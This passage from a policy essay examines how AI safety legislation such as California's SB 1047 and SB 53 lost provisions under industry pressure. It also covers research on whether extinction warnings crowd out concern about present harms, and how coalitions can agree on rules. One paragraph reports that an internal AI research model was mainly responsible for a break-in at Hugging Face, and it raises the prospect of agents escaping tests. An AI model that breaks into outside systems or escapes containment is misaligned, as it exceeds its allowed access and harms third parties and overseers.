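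Worker protections can lose out to safety in other ways too. The FRONTIER Act, for example, dropped its June draft's material on AI's effects on the workforce. Leicht would leave out such provisions on purpose. He wants Congress to pass strong but narrow frontier rules in exchange for overriding a wider range of state laws, and he tells safety groups not to add provisions on present harms because they would make the deal less attractive to the industry. A claims clerk could then lose a state protection without gaining a federal one. In a milder example from California, two weeks after signing SB 53, Newsom vetoed SB 7, which would have stopped employers from relying only on software to discipline or dismiss people. The bills were separate, and nobody has shown that he traded one for the other.

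### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's two frontier AI bills show how safety provisions can disappear even when a bill has almost no popular measures to displace them. Scott Wiener, then a state senator, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and later versions added a minimum training cost of $100 million. Early versions would have created a state office to oversee frontier models, made developers certify their compliance under penalty of perjury, and let the attorney general sue over poor safety practices before any harm occurred.

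In a letter that July, Anthropic asked for changes, and Wiener accepted many of them in August. The amended bill dropped the new office and the perjury penalty, and it let the attorney general seek penalties only after harm or when a threat was imminent. It required developers to take "reasonable care" against catastrophe instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that it wouldn't happen. Anthropic then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed it.

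SB 1047 had the kind of allies that McCoy recommends. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the National Organization for Women urged Newsom to sign it. On September 17 he signed two bills limiting the use of digital copies of performers, which the union wanted more than SB 1047. Twelve days later he vetoed SB 1047. His office boasted that he had signed 17 other AI bills in the previous month, on subjects such as deepfakes and watermarks.

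Opponents had also used everyday harms as an argument against the bill. Representative Zoe Lofgren, the Democrat who two years later would ask developers for 48-hour incident reports, complained that it focused on hypothetical dangers and neglected proven ones such as deepfakes, discrimination and lost jobs. Newsom similarly objected in his veto message that the bill singled out the largest models, whatever they did, and ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting.

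Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice. Their June 2025 report favored transparency, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers, and Wiener rewrote SB 53 to follow it. His July draft still required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement in September. Technology companies had long called such audits burdensome. Anthropic endorsed the bill that month, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the earlier veto. Leicht writes that opponents of AI regulation "ultimately shrugged and accepted" it.

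| Provision | SB 1047 as passed in 2024 | SB 53 as signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care to prevent catastrophe | Required, starting before training | Not required |
| Holding back a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Required, including for most internal use | Not required |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Independent audit | Every year from 2026 | Not required |
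| Published safety plan | Required | Required of large developers |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk |
| Whistleblower protection | All employees | Staff who handle the gravest risks |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the training compute, then 30% | $1 million per violation |
| Public computing cluster | Planning | Planning |

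SB 53 dropped all the duties in SB 1047 that could have stopped a developer from training or using a model. The duties it kept were to disclose information, and it added a duty to provide regular summaries of risk from internal use. It also lowered the penalties: for a model whose training compute cost $200 million, a first violation could have brought a $20 million penalty under SB 1047, compared with $1 million under SB 53.

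Company pressure and a wary governor explain these cuts. None of them made room for help to workers or households, so they don't fit Leicht's account of allies crowding out safety. The history also gives McCoy's view little support, because the actors' union got its own bills and the first safety bill failed anyway. It fits Leicht's advice about narrow groups somewhat better. Encode sponsored both safety bills, as did Economic Security California Action, a group concerned with economic inequality. The public computing cluster, meant to give researchers and small companies access to compute, was the closest either bill came to a popular benefit, and it stayed in the second.

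### Does worry about one risk displace worry about another?

Critics often complain that extinction warnings distract people from the harms AI is already causing. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in a 2025 article, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some read news headlines saying that AI threatened catastrophe, some read about its present effects on society, and some read about its benefits. The researchers then asked participants how concerned they were about various AI risks.

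The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained the greater concern by a wide margin. This is strong evidence against the simple version of the distraction argument, because the samples were large and the researchers had fixed their analysis in advance. But reading a few headlines is a mild treatment compared with years of news coverage, and the experiments measured concern, not how people vote or how legislators spend their time.

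Willingness to act differs much more between risks. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that messages about jobs and children were most likely to mobilize them and messages about existential risk least likely. In 2026, the research group Social Change Lab ran a randomized trial with 3,467 British adults. On its scale of willingness to act, environmental harm, the most mobilizing subject, scored 100, job loss 58 and human extinction 14. These results support Sherman's plan to recruit people through their own concerns. They also support Leicht's warning, because people who join over water use will probably want the movement to talk about water.

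People's attention may also be more limited than their worry. In a 2023 article, Matthew Sisco and colleagues reported that during the COVID-19 pandemic, worry about the virus did not reduce worry about climate change, but attention to climate change fell. Legislatures have limited time too. Even if voters fear both chatbots and engineered viruses, a committee with four months left has to choose which bill to finish.

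Some campaigners skip the public and talk directly to legislators about extinction. Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, argues that advocates wrongly assume lawmakers need careful persuasion, when most have never heard the argument. His organization, ControlAI, says 112 British lawmakers have backed its campaign on extinction risk, which it ran without bringing in current issues. That counts against the claim that campaigners can't reach politicians on extinction risk without allies. But signing a statement is a much smaller commitment than voting for a binding rule, and Britain's promised AI bill has stalled.

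### Agreement without shared reasons

Groups can support the same rule for different reasons. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this an "incompletely theorized agreement" in 1995. People can agree to protect an endangered species, for example, even if some value it for future medicines, others for its beauty and others as part of God's creation. If they had to agree on a reason first, they might never protect anything. Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied the idea to AI in a 2021 article, *Bridging the gap*, proposing that people who study AI's present harms and people who study its long-term dangers cooperate on selected policies that help both, while each group keeps its own priorities.

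The vote against the ban on state AI laws was an agreement of this kind. Musicians in Nashville, child-safety groups and people afraid of extinction all wanted to keep the states' power to act, and none had to say which laws the states should pass. Blocking a measure is the easiest case because everyone wants the same vote. Leicht reports that the coalition divided once the question became what Congress should do instead. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* likewise finds little connection among striking Hollywood writers, neighbors of a proposed data center and researchers who write about superintelligence.

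Agreement on a positive rule lasts longer if no group can get what it wants separately. Consider a duty to contain AI agents so that they can't break into other organizations' computers. A bank wants it to protect its accounts, and someone worried about loss of control wants it because an agent that escapes a test might do worse next time. Both need the duty to cover internal models. An internal research model was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in, so the bank would have good reason to refuse if the industry offered to accept the duty only for products on sale.

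A halt on data centers could lose some of its supporters, since cheaper electricity would satisfy them. A pause on AI has the same weakness, because the industry could settle with people who want to protect jobs by agreeing only to limits on how AI is used.

Supporters of a combined law also have to keep agreeing when it needs amending. A compute threshold has to keep falling as training gets more efficient, and groups that supported the law for other reasons may not return to lobby for a lower one. Whistleblower protection needs much less updating because it contains no threshold to lower.
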